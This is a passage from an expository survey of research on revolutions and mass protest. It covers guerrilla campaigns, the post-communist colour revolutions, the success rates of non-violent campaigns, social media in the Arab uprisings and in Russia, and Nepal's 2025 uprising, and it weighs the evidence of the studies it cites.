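The model has a second equilibrium, in which nobody joins a revolt because nobody expects anyone else to. Violence is useless in that case, so the vanguard makes only a minimal effort. Active vanguards therefore appear mainly in countries where a revolution was already more likely, and Kuran gave the same caution about agitators.

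Bueno de Mesquita uses the two equilibria to defend structural theorists against Geddes, who had found that foreign threats are common and revolutions rare. A lost war could make revolution more likely in countries where people are willing to join one another, and have no effect elsewhere. The defence is hard to test because nobody can directly observe which kind a country is. He suggests comparing regions or periods within one country, and concedes that Geddes's evidence is more persuasive for countries that did have uprisings at other times.

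A vanguard raises the chance of revolution on average if its violence also weakens the state. Cuba in 1958 probably fits this case best, since the guerrillas damaged the morale of Batista's army as well as showing that he was unpopular.

### When provocation backfires

Some governments have helped rebels by overreacting, as Somoza's did in Nicaragua. A 2011 study of the Vietnam War by Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas found that American and South Vietnamese bombing tended to shift villages towards Viet Cong control. But a 2009 study of Chechnya by Jason Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell more in villages that Russian artillery had shelled than in similar villages that it had not. The results may differ because the Viet Cong had an organization in the countryside that could take in angry villagers, while the Chechen rebels were losing theirs.

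Rebels also may not intend to provoke a forceful response. Carter, in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks*, points out that theory is consistent both with groups that seek one and with groups that try to avoid one, and that scholars know little about when groups do either.

Uruguay is a clear example of provocation that backfired. It was one of the most stable democracies in South America when the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group, began their campaign in the 1960s. The army had crushed them by the end of 1972, and in 1973 it helped the president close parliament, beginning a dictatorship that lasted until 1985. The guerrillas had helped bring on a crisis, but the army was much better placed to use it.

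In Guatemala, the army massacred tens of thousands of people in the early 1980s, mostly in Mayan villages, and broke the guerrillas' base of support. Elsewhere, governments weakened rebels by holding competitive elections. Wickham-Crowley thinks most of the later movements faded for one of these two reasons.

*The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (Abrahms, 2012) compared 125 violent campaigns and found that those against civilians won concessions from governments significantly less often than guerrilla campaigns against military targets. Abrahms measured concessions, not the overthrow of governments, but a group that cannot win even a concession is unlikely to take over the state.

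### How often it has worked

Wickham-Crowley examined eleven cases closely, six from the first wave and five from the second, and guerrillas took power in two of them, or 18 percent. That figure probably overstates the success rate of focos, because it leaves out many smaller ones that collapsed within months. Cuba was one of the six first-wave cases, and none of the other five repeated its victory.

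The Sandinistas began in the early 1960s by imitating the Cuban revolution, and they lost repeatedly. They won in Nicaragua in 1979, after years of organizing and an alliance with businessmen. By then the dictator, Somoza, had enraged much of the country by profiting from the aid sent after an earthquake in 1972, and many Nicaraguans blamed him for the murder of a popular newspaper editor in January 1978. As in Cuba, the guerrillas greatly expanded an opportunity that the dictator had largely created himself.

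In the other nine cases the government was not a personal dictatorship, and the guerrillas lost every time. Nine losses are too few to prove that a small group can never create an opening in a sturdier state. If such attempts succeeded 28 percent of the time, nine failures in a row would still happen about once in twenty. But the many small focos that failed suggest the true rate is far lower.

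## Colour revolutions: can a trained method of protest travel?

Rebels across Latin America copied Cuba's method for three decades, and only Nicaragua's took power. Opposition movements in the post-communist countries did better with a mostly peaceful method that they copied from one another. Between 2000 and 2005, crowds protesting against stolen elections drove out the rulers of Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan. These colour revolutions, as they became known, were political revolutions at most, not social ones.

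### Four stolen elections

Joshua Tucker recounts the four cases in *Enough! Electoral Fraud, Collective Action Problems, and Post-Communist Colored Revolutions* (2007). In Serbia, Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, called an early election for 24 September 2000. The official count gave his challenger, Vojislav Koštunica, 48.2 percent, just short of the majority he needed to avoid a second round. The opposition had sent out 25,000 monitors, whose count showed Koštunica winning 55 percent to 35. On 5 October more than half a million people marched on Belgrade and seized the parliament and the state television station. Milošević resigned the next day.

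Georgia held a parliamentary election on 2 November 2003, and protests grew after the region of Ajaria reported implausible results. On 22 November the opposition leader Mikheil Saakashvili led a crowd into parliament with a rose in his hand. President Eduard Shevardnadze's bodyguards hurried him out, and he resigned the next day.

After Ukraine's presidential run-off of 21 November 2004, the election commission declared Viktor Yanukovych, the outgoing president's chosen successor, the winner by 49.5 percent to 46.6. Independent exit polls had put his opponent, Viktor Yushchenko, ahead by 52 to 43. Yushchenko's supporters camped in the centre of Kyiv for weeks in freezing weather. The Supreme Court annulled the result, and Yushchenko won the repeat vote in December by 52 to 44.

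Kyrgyzstan's opposition won only 6 of 75 seats in the parliamentary elections of February and March 2005. Protesters took over government offices in the south, and then an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 gathered in Bishkek, the capital. President Askar Akayev fled to Russia. Looters caused an estimated $100 million in damage, and six protesters reportedly died.

### The shared method

The political scientist Mark Beissinger calls this kind of action modular, meaning that people in one country base it largely on an earlier success elsewhere. In *Structure and Example in Modular Political Phenomena* (2007), Beissinger describes a model that changed a little with each use. Its main elements were:

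- a fraudulent election, which supplied both the grievance and the date;
- many election observers, who often ran a parallel count by collecting results from polling stations and adding them up independently;
- a youth movement, formed before the vote, that mocked the government and prepared people to protest;
- an opposition united behind one candidate or bloc;
- large non-violent demonstrations after the official result, using ideas from the American writer Gene Sharp;
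- money, training and diplomatic pressure from abroad.

Activists carried the method from country to country. The Serbian youth movement Otpor ("Resistance") had helped bring down Milošević. In the spring of 2003, the Soros Foundation paid for Georgian activists to visit Belgrade, and within days of returning they founded Kmara ("Enough") with 20 students. Kmara grew to about 3,000 members and borrowed Otpor's clenched-fist logo. Fourteen leaders of Pora, a Ukrainian youth movement, trained with Otpor veterans in Serbia. Young Kyrgyz who had gone to Ukraine as election observers came home and founded KelKel.

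Foreign governments were openly involved too. Beissinger reports that the United States spent $41 million on Serbian civic groups before Milošević fell and $65 million on promoting democracy in Ukraine in the years before 2004. He considers some of the foreign support critical, but he rejects the conclusion of many Russian commentators that the CIA staged the revolutions, because each movement began with local people and local complaints.

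### Why fraud brings people out

Tucker explains the timing of the protests with Olson's collective action problem, in which everyone can leave it to others to act. A driver who refuses to bribe a policeman may spend the night in jail, and the police will be as corrupt as before. Transparency International ranked all four countries among the most corrupt in the world, yet most people put up with the corruption most of the time.

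A stolen election wrongs millions of voters on the same day. Each knows that the others know about it, so each can expect the safety of a crowd. A successful protest can replace the government, so the possible gain is also larger. The opportunity expires when the declared winners take office, which discourages people from waiting for others to act. The presence of foreign observers and journalists may also make soldiers less likely to shoot.

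Tucker limits the argument to fraud that seems to have changed who won, and he says it explains why people protest, not whether they succeed. Like Khomeini's vagueness in 1978, outrage at fraud helps a coalition form but leaves the new ruler with shallow support. Within six months of the Orange Revolution, the *Kiev Post*, which had backed Yushchenko, was asking how his government was any more honest than the last one.

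Beissinger lists 29 elections between 2000 and 2006 that international observers judged seriously flawed. Nobody organized a protest after 15 of them, and only four led to a revolution, so a flawed election is plainly not enough. But protests held between elections drew far fewer people. Belarusian activists tried to start a revolution in April 2005, a few weeks after Akayev's fall, and drew 2,500 people. After the presidential election of March 2006 they drew about 20,000. Armenian activists drew 25,000 after the presidential vote of February 2003, but no more than about 3,000 when they tried to imitate Georgia's revolution in April 2004.

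### Can example make up for weakness?

Before 2000, most specialists thought that conditions in these countries were poor for revolution. Beissinger argues that they were partly right but treated each country as a separate case. A success abroad raises hopes and supplies a tested plan, as the civil rights movement did for later movements. It can therefore partly make up for advantages a movement lacks, such as seats in parliament or experience of large protests. In Kuran's terms, a foreign example lowers the thresholds at which people will join.

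If this is right, later imitators should start from weaker positions than the pioneers. Beissinger found that youth movements modelled on Otpor appeared slowly at first and then multiplied after Ukraine's revolution. They tended to form earlier in countries with more university students, lower infant mortality, more political freedom and less oil, though he had too few countries to test whether these differences could be due to chance. He also found that protest after a flawed election was more likely where local activists invoked foreign revolutions or had foreign help, a pattern that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. But foreign trainers probably preferred countries where activists already meant to protest, so the pattern doesn't prove that foreign examples caused the protests.

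He also scored each country on ten conditions that should help a revolution succeed, including a record of electoral fraud, opposition seats in parliament, a tradition of mass protest, weakened ties between the regime and its police, and an economy that does not depend on energy exports. Georgia and Ukraine had all ten, although his table lists their totals as eleven. Serbia had nine and Kyrgyzstan seven.

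Kyrgyzstan is Beissinger's main example of a movement that won with few advantages. The movement's leaders had regarded the spring protests as practice for a presidential election. Then men loyal to the government beat demonstrators in Bishkek, and angry young people stormed the presidential palace. Beissinger thinks the opposition was too small to win peacefully and succeeded only because the protest turned violent. President Akayev had also refused at first to order force, against his aides' advice.

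Rulers learned from these events as well. Two months after Akayev fell, troops in neighbouring Uzbekistan fired on demonstrators in the city of Andijan, killing up to five hundred people. Other governments closed foreign foundations, created their own youth movements or arrested opponents before the vote. Some manipulated the campaign so that they didn't have to falsify the count. Beissinger contrasts this with the late 1980s, when nationalist movements spread across the Soviet Union and many Communist officials joined them because the state already seemed to be disintegrating. By 2007 he expected few further successes among the post-communist states.

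The failures of 2005 and 2006 fit this account. Opposition leaders from Azerbaijan had flown to Kyiv to learn how Ukrainians had won, and about 20,000 people protested after Azerbaijan's flawed election of November 2005, but the government kept power. In Belarus in 2006, rival politicians united behind Alyaksandr Milinkevich against President Alyaksandr Lukashenka. Serbs had helped their youth movement, Zubr. The opposition also used jokes, a campaign colour and a tent camp, but police cleared the camp within a week.

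Many observers thought Lukashenka would have won an honest count in 2006. If so, the fraud did not change the winner, and by Tucker's reasoning people had less to gain from protesting.

### Unpaid police and missing parties

Lucan Way (2008), in *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions*, argues that scholars gave too much credit to the spread of protest methods between countries. He compares the revolutions to several drivers stopping at a petrol station, who have more likely run low on fuel than copied the car in front. Elections and demonstrations were also the obvious way to challenge these rulers. Before the Rose Revolution, many people already expected Shevardnadze to leave office by 2005 and Yushchenko to be a serious contender in 2004.

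Way looks instead at a ruler's defences. In countries with few ties to the West, he expects a ruler to stay in power if he has at least one of three things: a ruling party held together by more than patronage, security forces that have won a major conflict, or control over much of the country's wealth. Where ties to the West are close, as in Serbia, foreign pressure makes staying in power much harder.

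The rulers who fell were short of all three. Shevardnadze's party had broken up by early 2002, and its former leaders led the protests against him. His interior minister later said the police had gone unpaid for three months, and asked why they should have obeyed. Kyrgyz police often had to buy their own fuel and uniforms, and in the south some agreed with protesters to stand aside. Serbia had lost four wars, and its government was behind on wages. Way adds that Milošević called the early election because he feared the damaged power grid would not last the winter, so a crisis of the state helped create the opportunity that the opposition used.

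The table shows Beissinger's crowd figures and scores beside Way's evidence about the state. Beissinger scored the last three countries for elections due in 2007 and 2008.

| Country and year of protest | Largest crowd | Beissinger's conditions met, out of ten | The state's means of defence, according to Way | Ruler fell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, 2000 | 600,000 | 9 | Lost wars, late wages | Yes |
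| Georgia, 2003 | 100,000 | 10 | Unpaid police, broken party | Yes |
| Ukraine, 2004 | 1,000,000 | 10 | Well-paid forces, no single party | Yes |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2005 | 15,000 | 7 | Badly paid police, no real party | Yes |
| Armenia, 2003 | 25,000 | 7 | Forces that had won a war in 1994 | No |
| Azerbaijan, 2005 | 20,000 | 3 | Forces funded by oil and gas | No |
| Belarus, 2006 | 20,000 | 3 | Control of about 80 percent of the economy | No |

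Armenia and Kyrgyzstan have the same score on Beissinger's list but different outcomes, and Way's factors explain why. Armenia's veterans and police had already put down protests by more than 100,000 people after a rigged election in 1996. Kyrgyz officials lost regional headquarters to a few hundred people.

Crowd size is a poor predictor of which side wins. Way estimates that the successful Georgian protests drew only tens of thousands of people, fewer than Beissinger estimates, while hundreds of thousands of Serbs protested for 88 days in the winter of 1996–97 without removing Milošević. Between those protests and his fall, Serbia lost Kosovo after NATO bombed it, which supports Way's argument. But students also founded Otpor in that period, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the war from that of the movement.

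The case for the movement is strongest in Ukraine. The security forces there were large, well paid and disciplined enough to keep protesters out of government buildings, and Way accepts that only a huge demonstration could have worked. But he doubts that foreign help was decisive. Foreign donors supplied about 2 percent of Pora's resources, while Ukrainian businessmen provided much of the more than $100 million that funded Yushchenko's campaign. The opposition had also learned from its own experience to avoid violence, after street fighting in 2001 badly damaged its reputation.

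Serbia's opposition was less peaceful than its reputation suggests. Young men set fire to the parliament with petrol bombs, and armed veterans planned to take over key buildings. Zoran Djindjić, who organized the uprising, later said security forces had to know that using violence would be risky for them.

### Were weak rulers bound to fall?

Way's critics answered in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2009. Valerie Bunce and Sharon Wolchik, in *Debating the Color Revolutions*, agree that some regimes are more vulnerable than others, but point out that even very weak ones can last. They credit the victories to united oppositions that registered voters, ran ambitious campaigns and monitored the count. They think this work gave voters a reason to turn out and tipped several close elections. Beissinger, in a reply with the same title, adds that weak government alone can't explain why the revolutions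 looked so alike or why attempts multiplied so quickly.

Beissinger's list of elections partly supports them. Georgia held a flawed presidential election in April 2000, and nobody organized a protest. Way can reply that Shevardnadze's party was still intact then. Kyrgyzstan is harder for him to explain. Akayev held two flawed elections in 2000, and neither drew more than 3,000 protesters. His police were surely no better paid then, and one clear difference by 2005 was that Kyrgyz activists had just watched Georgians and Ukrainians win. But Kyrgyz protesters drove out two more presidents, in 2010 and 2020, long after the wave had passed, so the state's weakness probably mattered more to the outcome than the foreign example.

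In *Democratization by Elections*, Bunce and Wolchik tried to weigh the two explanations by examining fourteen attempts to defeat authoritarian leaders through elections between 1996 and 2009, eight of which succeeded. They concluded that the regime's vulnerability and the opposition's use of the whole electoral method best explained the results. These factors are hard to separate, though, because a weak ruler cannot stop his opponents from using the whole method. In Belarus, where the state employed most people on short contracts, most of the activists Way met had no regular job. They had united behind one candidate but could hardly pay for a national campaign.

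Way replied to his critics that foreign example was one chance factor among several, and not necessarily the most important. His forecasts have a mixed record. In 2008 he named Armenia and Belarus as particularly vulnerable because neither ruler had a strong party. Armenia's leader resigned in 2018 after less than two weeks of mass protest. In Belarus, Lukashenka faced far larger crowds in 2020 than in 2006, but he had Russian backing, his security forces stayed loyal, and he kept power.

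### How often non-violent campaigns succeed

The colour revolutions are a small part of a larger record. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within about a year of its peak and had a clear effect on the outcome. By that measure, 53 percent of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones, according to Civic Resilience's *Why Nonviolence Works*.

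Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the gap to participation. Far more people will join a march than an armed band, and a large, varied crowd has more relatives and friends among the police and officials. They also found that nearly every non-violent campaign succeeded once 3.5 percent of the population actively took part. A newsletter essay by cmarmitage, *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, notes that one campaign, in Bahrain, failed despite passing that level, and that most successful campaigns never reached it. Ukraine's largest crowd was about 2 percent of the population.

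These rates do not show that a given movement would double its chances by giving up arms. People tend to take up arms where the government shoots peaceful protesters, so the violent campaigns may have faced tougher opponents. Guevara's imitators fought some strong governments, whereas Otpor's early imitators faced some of the weakest states in the region.

The data also leave out many failed campaigns. The researchers took most violent campaigns from lists of wars, which usually require a thousand battle deaths, so most failed focos are missing. Many short-lived peaceful movements probably are too. These omissions inflate both success rates, and nobody knows which one they inflate more. Campaigns like Serbia's, in which hundreds of thousands marched peacefully while a few fought, are also hard to classify.

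Charles Crabtree and John Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data and found the estimates unstable. They conclude that cross-national evidence gives no clear basis for saying that non-violent campaigns are substantially more effective, but add that this doesn't mean non-violence backfires. Their working paper is recent, and other researchers have had little time to check it, but it is a good reason not to treat the two-to-one ratio as a law.

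### The fall in success since 2010

Even by Chenoweth's own figures, non-violent campaigns succeed much less often now than in the 1990s, when their success rate peaked. Since 2010, fewer than 34 percent of them have succeeded, compared with 8 percent of violent campaigns, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*. Their lead over violent campaigns has still grown, from about two to one to four to one. Chenoweth's Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard reports that governments have defeated about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010. These movements are a narrower group, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

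Harsher repression is only part of the explanation. Peace Science Digest reports that 92 percent of non-violent campaigns since 2007 faced some lethal violence, compared with 80 percent between 1900 and 2006. That rise is modest, and mass killings of peaceful protesters became less frequent over the same years. Waging Nonviolence (2017) explains that Chenoweth gives more weight to rulers' political skill. Rulers reward the officials they need, infiltrate opposition movements to divide them, and put more effort into appearing legitimate. She also suggests that many newer movements know less about organizing and that more have a violent fringe. Campaigns also involve a smaller share of the population than they used to.

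Beissinger had predicted much of this in 2007 for a single region, expecting imitators to have fewer advantages and rulers to be better prepared. Way's approach suggests another cause, that the weakest rulers fell first and the survivors had always been harder to remove. Protesters across the Arab world faced both kinds of ruler in 2011, since only some rulers had armies willing to fire on the crowds.

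## The Arab uprisings: social media, hardship and armies

On 17 December 2010, Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in the Tunisian town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after an official confiscated his goods. Protests spread to the capital, and on 14 January 2011 President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled to Saudi Arabia after 23 years in power. Mass protests in Egypt began on 25 January, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Within weeks, crowds from Yemen to Syria were chanting the same slogan, "The people want to bring down the regime."

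The results varied widely:

- **Tunisia** held free elections, though President Kais Saied took most powers for himself in 2021.
- **Egypt's** army took over from Mubarak, allowed an election, and removed the elected president in 2013.
- **Libya's** rebels defeated Muammar Qaddafi after seven months of NATO bombing, and the country later split in a civil war.
- **Yemen's** president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, gave up power in a negotiated deal after part of his army had turned against him.
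- **Bahrain's** monarchy crushed the protests in about a month.
- **Syria** fell into a civil war, which President Bashar al-Assad survived until December 2024.
- The kings and emirs of **Morocco, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states** all kept their thrones.

Crowds in most of these countries used the same slogan, watched the same satellite channels and had the same example to copy. This can help explain why so many uprisings started within three months, but not why they ended so differently.

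Hardship doesn't explain the differences well either. World food prices reached a record in early 2011, and about 30 percent of young Tunisians who wanted work had none. But Jordan and Morocco had many unemployed young people too. Neither Tunisia nor Egypt was in recession in 2010, although Egypt's growth had slowed since 2008.

### Did social media bring people out?

*Social Media and the Decision to Participate in Political Protest* (Tufekci and Wilson, 2012) reports a survey of about a thousand people who had protested in Cairo's Tahrir Square. Most had heard about the protests from someone they knew, whether through Facebook, by phone or face to face. People who used social media were much more likely to have gone on the first day, even after Tufekci and Wilson allowed for other differences between them. About half had shared photos or videos of the demonstrations, mainly on Facebook.

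In Egypt, the crowd on 25 January was far bigger than expected, and it persuaded many others to join the next large protest on 28 January. If Facebook brought out the first protesters, it may have had a large effect even though most Egyptians did not use it.

But everyone in the survey had protested, so we can only compare early protesters with later ones, not with people who stayed at home. The interviewers also found people by asking earlier respondents to recommend others, which tends to produce a sample of friends. And Egyptians who used Facebook for politics in 2011 were probably already keener to protest.

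Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld and three colleagues collected 13.8 million tweets from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and found that when people in a country coordinated their messages more closely, more protests tended to follow the next day. Steinert-Threlkeld's *Spontaneous Collective Action* (2017), which used daily protest counts from 16 countries over 14 months, found that coordination among people at the edges of the social network affected the level of protest, while the people at its centre had no effect. He concluded that protests come from the "decentralized coordination of individuals".

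This is a problem for voluntarists who credit leaders, because it suggests that famous activists with many followers did less to bring people out than large numbers of little-known people who agreed on a time and place. But the evidence is only a correlation. People tweet about a march they already plan to attend, so the tweets could precede the protest without causing it.

By contrast, the United States Institute of Peace report *Blogs and Bullets II* concluded that new media played no significant part in protest within countries or in its spread between them. The report tracked links shortened by bit.ly, which people often shared on Twitter, and noted that other kinds of data might give a different answer. Steinert-Threlkeld's results suggest that this caveat was justified, since people can agree on a meeting place without sharing a link.

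### Did the protests come first?

Wolfsfeld, Segev and Sheafer examined political, media and protest data from twenty Arab countries and the Palestinian Authority in *Social Media and the Arab Spring*. They found that a large rise in the use of new media was much more likely to follow a large amount of protest than to precede it. They also argue that understanding what social media does in a country requires first looking at its politics.

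The timing makes sense, because people go online for news once something has happened. It counts against the idea that a burst of online activity set off the uprisings, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect beforehand. A few thousand early protesters could have organized on Facebook without changing a country's total use of it much.

Egypt's government unintentionally tested how much the protests depended on the internet when it cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011. That day's protests overwhelmed the police. Navid Hassanpour, then a graduate student at Yale, argued that the shutdown made the unrest worse for three reasons, quoted by Poynter (2011) and CBS News. The shutdown drew in "apolitical citizens unaware of or uninterested in the unrest", forced people to meet face to face, and broke the rebellion into many local ones that were harder to police. Paolo Gerbaudo,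 who studies digital activism, also argues that the shutdown backfired.

Hassanpour supported this with a threshold model, which Slee (2011) describes as an extension of Granovetter's. In Hassanpour's version, each person watches only her own contacts, not the whole crowd. Suppose a woman will protest once half of the people she can observe are protesting. Online she follows ten people, two of whom are protesting, so she stays at home. After the shutdown she can observe only three neighbours. If they include the same two protesters, two-thirds of the people she can see are protesting, and she joins.

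The same shutdown could keep someone else at home. A man who had seen six of his ten contacts protesting might then see only three neighbours, all of whom had stayed in. So the model shows that a shutdown can increase protest, but not that it usually does.

Egypt in 2011 is also weak evidence for the theory because so much else happened on the same day as the blackout. Activists had already called for a "Friday of Anger" on 28 January, and noon prayers had gathered people in mosques across the country. Iran's regime defeated protests during a similar blackout in January 2026, but its forces were willing to shoot, whereas Egypt's police left the streets and its army did not fire. What soldiers do probably matters more than internet access.

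### Oil, inheritance and the armies

Brownlee, Masoud and Reynolds, in *The Arab Spring*, ask why regime change took place in only four Arab countries. They argue in Good Authority's *Why the modest harvest of the Arab Spring* that uprisings succeeded without foreign help only where the ruler lacked major oil revenue and the country had no precedent of a ruler inheriting power. Oil revenue pays for police and soldiers and lets a government buy support, according to Harvard Gazette's *Oil and dynastic rule influence Arab Spring outcomes*. Generals who have already accepted a ruler's son or brother have shown loyalty to the family, not just to one man.

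The table applies these two conditions to the main cases and shows what had happened by the end of 2012.

| | Ruler had not inherited power | Ruler had inherited power |
|---|---|---|
| Little oil | Tunisia, Egypt, Yemen: ruler fell | Jordan, Morocco: ruler survived. Syria: civil war, ruler survived |
| Much oil | Algeria: ruler survived. Libya: ruler fell after NATO bombing | Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, United Arab Emirates: ruler survived |

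Brownlee and his colleagues found this pattern after the events, and the cell that matters most contains only three countries. Monarchs also had other advantages. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and other benefits in early 2011. Morocco's king offered a new constitution, which voters approved that July.

Later events only partly fit the theory. Sudan fits, because it lost most of its oil when South Sudan became independent in 2011, and officers overthrew President Omar al-Bashir in 2019 after months of protest. Algeria fits less well, because it still had plenty of oil when its generals pushed out President Abdelaziz Bouteflika that year, though lower prices had cut its income. Assad, who had inherited power, lost Syria to armed rebels in less than two weeks in 2024. So oil and inheritance seem to delay a ruler's fall rather than prevent it.

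Brownlee and his colleagues deliberately set aside activists' tactics, social networks and rulers' immediate decisions, as the Dublin Review of Books notes. Armies are where these long-run causes had their effect, and the armies of four countries made quite different choices:

- **Tunisia.** Ben Ali had relied on the police and kept the army small, poor and out of politics. When the police lost control, he sent in soldiers, who did not fire on the crowds. A popular story that their commander, General Rachid Ammar, refused an order to shoot is doubtful, but the army plainly had little reason to kill for Ben Ali.
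- **Egypt.** The army had much more to protect, including a large business empire. On 31 January it announced that it would not use force against the people. It then stood by while Mubarak's supporters attacked Tahrir Square on 2 February, and it took power itself nine days later. Many generals disliked the prospect of Mubarak's son Gamal, a banker, as the next president. By dropping Mubarak they kept their own position.
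- **Bahrain.** The ruling family is Sunni and most citizens are Shi'a. The family recruited its forces mainly from Sunnis, including many from abroad, so few soldiers had relatives in the crowd. Troops shot protesters in February. In mid-March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates arrived, and Bahraini forces cleared the protesters' camp two days later.
- **Syria.** Assad belongs to the Alawite minority, and relatives and other Alawites commanded the best units. Tens of thousands of mostly Sunni conscripts deserted, but whole units rarely changed sides. The deserters who took up arms helped turn the uprising into a war.

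These choices closely match what the theory of military defection predicts from recruitment, treatment and foreign support. Protesters in Bahrain could hardly have persuaded foreign recruits to change sides. Persuasion had a better chance in Egypt, where demonstrators chanted that the army and the people were "one hand", which gave conscripts a reason not to shoot. But the slogans did not cause the generals' dislike of Gamal Mubarak, which was several years old by then.

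### Mobile phones and downturns in Africa

It is hard to tell from one wave of uprisings whether phones cause protest, because places with more phones also tend to be richer and more urban, among other differences. Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, dealt with this by comparing small areas within the same African countries between 1998 and 2012, as basic mobile networks spread across the continent. In many of these places people had never had a landline.

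The two economists combined maps of phone coverage, accurate to between 1 and 23 square kilometres, with the locations of protests in news reports. Their summary for Microeconomic Insights explains that they used lightning to deal with the remaining differences between areas. Lightning damages phone masts, so companies built networks more slowly where storms were frequent. If lightning affects protest only through phones, comparing stormy areas with calm ones isolates the effect of phones. To check this assumption, they looked at years before an area could have had coverage and found no link between lightning and protest.

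They found that phone coverage increased protest only during economic downturns. When a country's growth falls by one standard deviation, or about 4 percentage points, protest per person rises by between 8 and 23 percent more in an area with full coverage than in an area with none, depending on the measure of protest. The effect was strongest in cities, in places with a history of conflict, under undemocratic governments and where the government controlled the press.

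Manacorda and Tesei also used the Afrobarometer, a survey of Africans' political attitudes and activities, to find out how phones had this effect. About half of it came from information, since people with phones reacted more strongly to bad economic conditions. The other half came from coordination, since people with phones were also more likely to protest when their neighbours did.

This is some of the best evidence that messages need a crisis to have an effect. A network that carried every kind of message, including calls to protest, made no measurable difference while the economy was growing well. It spread bad news when there was some, and it helped angry people find each other. On this evidence, communication amplifies existing discontent but does little to create it.

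The finding has limits. Phone coverage measures how easily people can talk, not how persuasive anyone is, so a very skilled campaign might still succeed in a good year. A slowdown of 4 points is also much milder than state bankruptcy or military defeat. Many countries have such a slowdown every few years, so an organizer who needed nothing worse would not have to wait long. Protest can also cause a downturn, as it did in Tunisia and Libya in 2011, which makes the last years of the data harder to interpret. Finally, the study counts all protests, and most protests don't threaten a government.

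### A social network and a stolen election in Russia

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies the protests that followed Russia's parliamentary election of 4 December 2011. Observers and voters had posted videos of people stuffing ballot boxes or voting several times, which state television largely ignored. The following weekend, people protested in Moscow and many other cities.

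They examined VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network similar to Facebook. Pavel Durov launched it in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and its first users were mostly his fellow students. These students told friends and relatives in their home towns about it, so VK got an early start in places that happened to send students to the university at the time.

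Enikolopov and his colleagues used this accident as a natural experiment. For each of 625 cities, they counted the students it had sent to St Petersburg who were within two years of Durov's age, and those a few years older or younger. A city that always sends many students there may be unusual in other ways, but a city that sent a few more in Durov's years than before or after probably did so by chance. Only the number of students of about Durov's age predicted how many people in the city used VK in 2011.

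They estimated that 10 percent more VK users made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19 percent. In a typical city, that means about 50 more protesters for every 1,000 more users. The increase is from a small base, since only about 0.4 percent of people protested in cities that had a protest. A plain comparison of cities, without the student data, gives an effect of only about 0.6 percentage points. Enikolopov and his colleagues think this is too low because people who join VK may be less inclined to protest for other reasons.

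The most surprising result concerns what VK did to people's opinions. In cities where more people used it, the government's party and candidates won more votes, not fewer. In a survey a few weeks before the election, people in those cities were also less likely to say that they might protest. So VK had apparently not turned its users against the government. Enikolopov and his colleagues conclude that it helped people who were already angry to organize, and three other findings support them:

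- The effect was larger in bigger cities, where it is harder to organize without help.
- In larger cities, protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, although both networks carried the news of fraud.
- VK made no difference until about a quarter of a city's population used it, as a threshold model would predict.

They acknowledge one other possibility. News of the fraud appeared only after the survey, and it might have changed users' opinions within days.

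The numbers deserve less confidence now than in 2020. The *Online Corrigendum* (2023) reported that 58 of the 625 cities had the wrong coordinates, which had distorted two control variables, the distances to Moscow and St Petersburg. With the correct distances, the student numbers no longer predicted VK use. The F-statistic, the usual measure of how well they predict it, fell from about 11 to 0.7. Economists generally want at least 10, and an estimate that relies on so weak a prediction is close to worthless.

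The three argue that a regression can't handle both corrected distances at once, because they are almost identical for most cities, with a correlation of 0.98. When they used only one of the distances, or replaced both with driving distances, the original results returned. They may be right, but cities near St Petersburg could also have taken up the network early for reasons unrelated to Durov's classmates. The small gap between the two distances depends on whether a city is nearer to St Petersburg than to Moscow, and in the corrected regression that gap predicts VK use well. In every version of the corrected analysis, cities with more students of Durov's age still had more protests, but it is less certain than it first seemed that VK was the reason.

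If the study is right, it fits the African one. Electoral fraud triggered the Russian protests, as it did the colour revolutions, rather than a recession, but in both places the technology seems to have helped people act on a grievance it had not created. The Russian protests failed, fading after police arrested dozens of people over clashes in Moscow in May 2012. Durov had refused the security service's request to block opposition groups on VK, but by 2014 he had lost control of the company. A movement that depends on a social network can lose it if the state can take over the company that runs it.

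### Nepal, 2025

In early September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. Many young Nepalis had been using them to share pictures of politicians' children living in luxury. On 8 September they marched on parliament in Kathmandu, and security forces killed 19 of them, according to Jamhoor's *A generational change in Nepali politics*. The home minister resigned that day, but Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli refused to resign.

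The next day crowds burned government buildings and party offices and attacked politicians in their homes. The army rescued some of the politicians and flew Oli to a barracks, but it did not fight to keep him in office, and he resigned. Young activists then used Discord, a chat platform, to discuss who should lead an interim government. They chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, and thousands of people endorsed her in an informal online poll. IANS's *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* puts the final death toll at 77.

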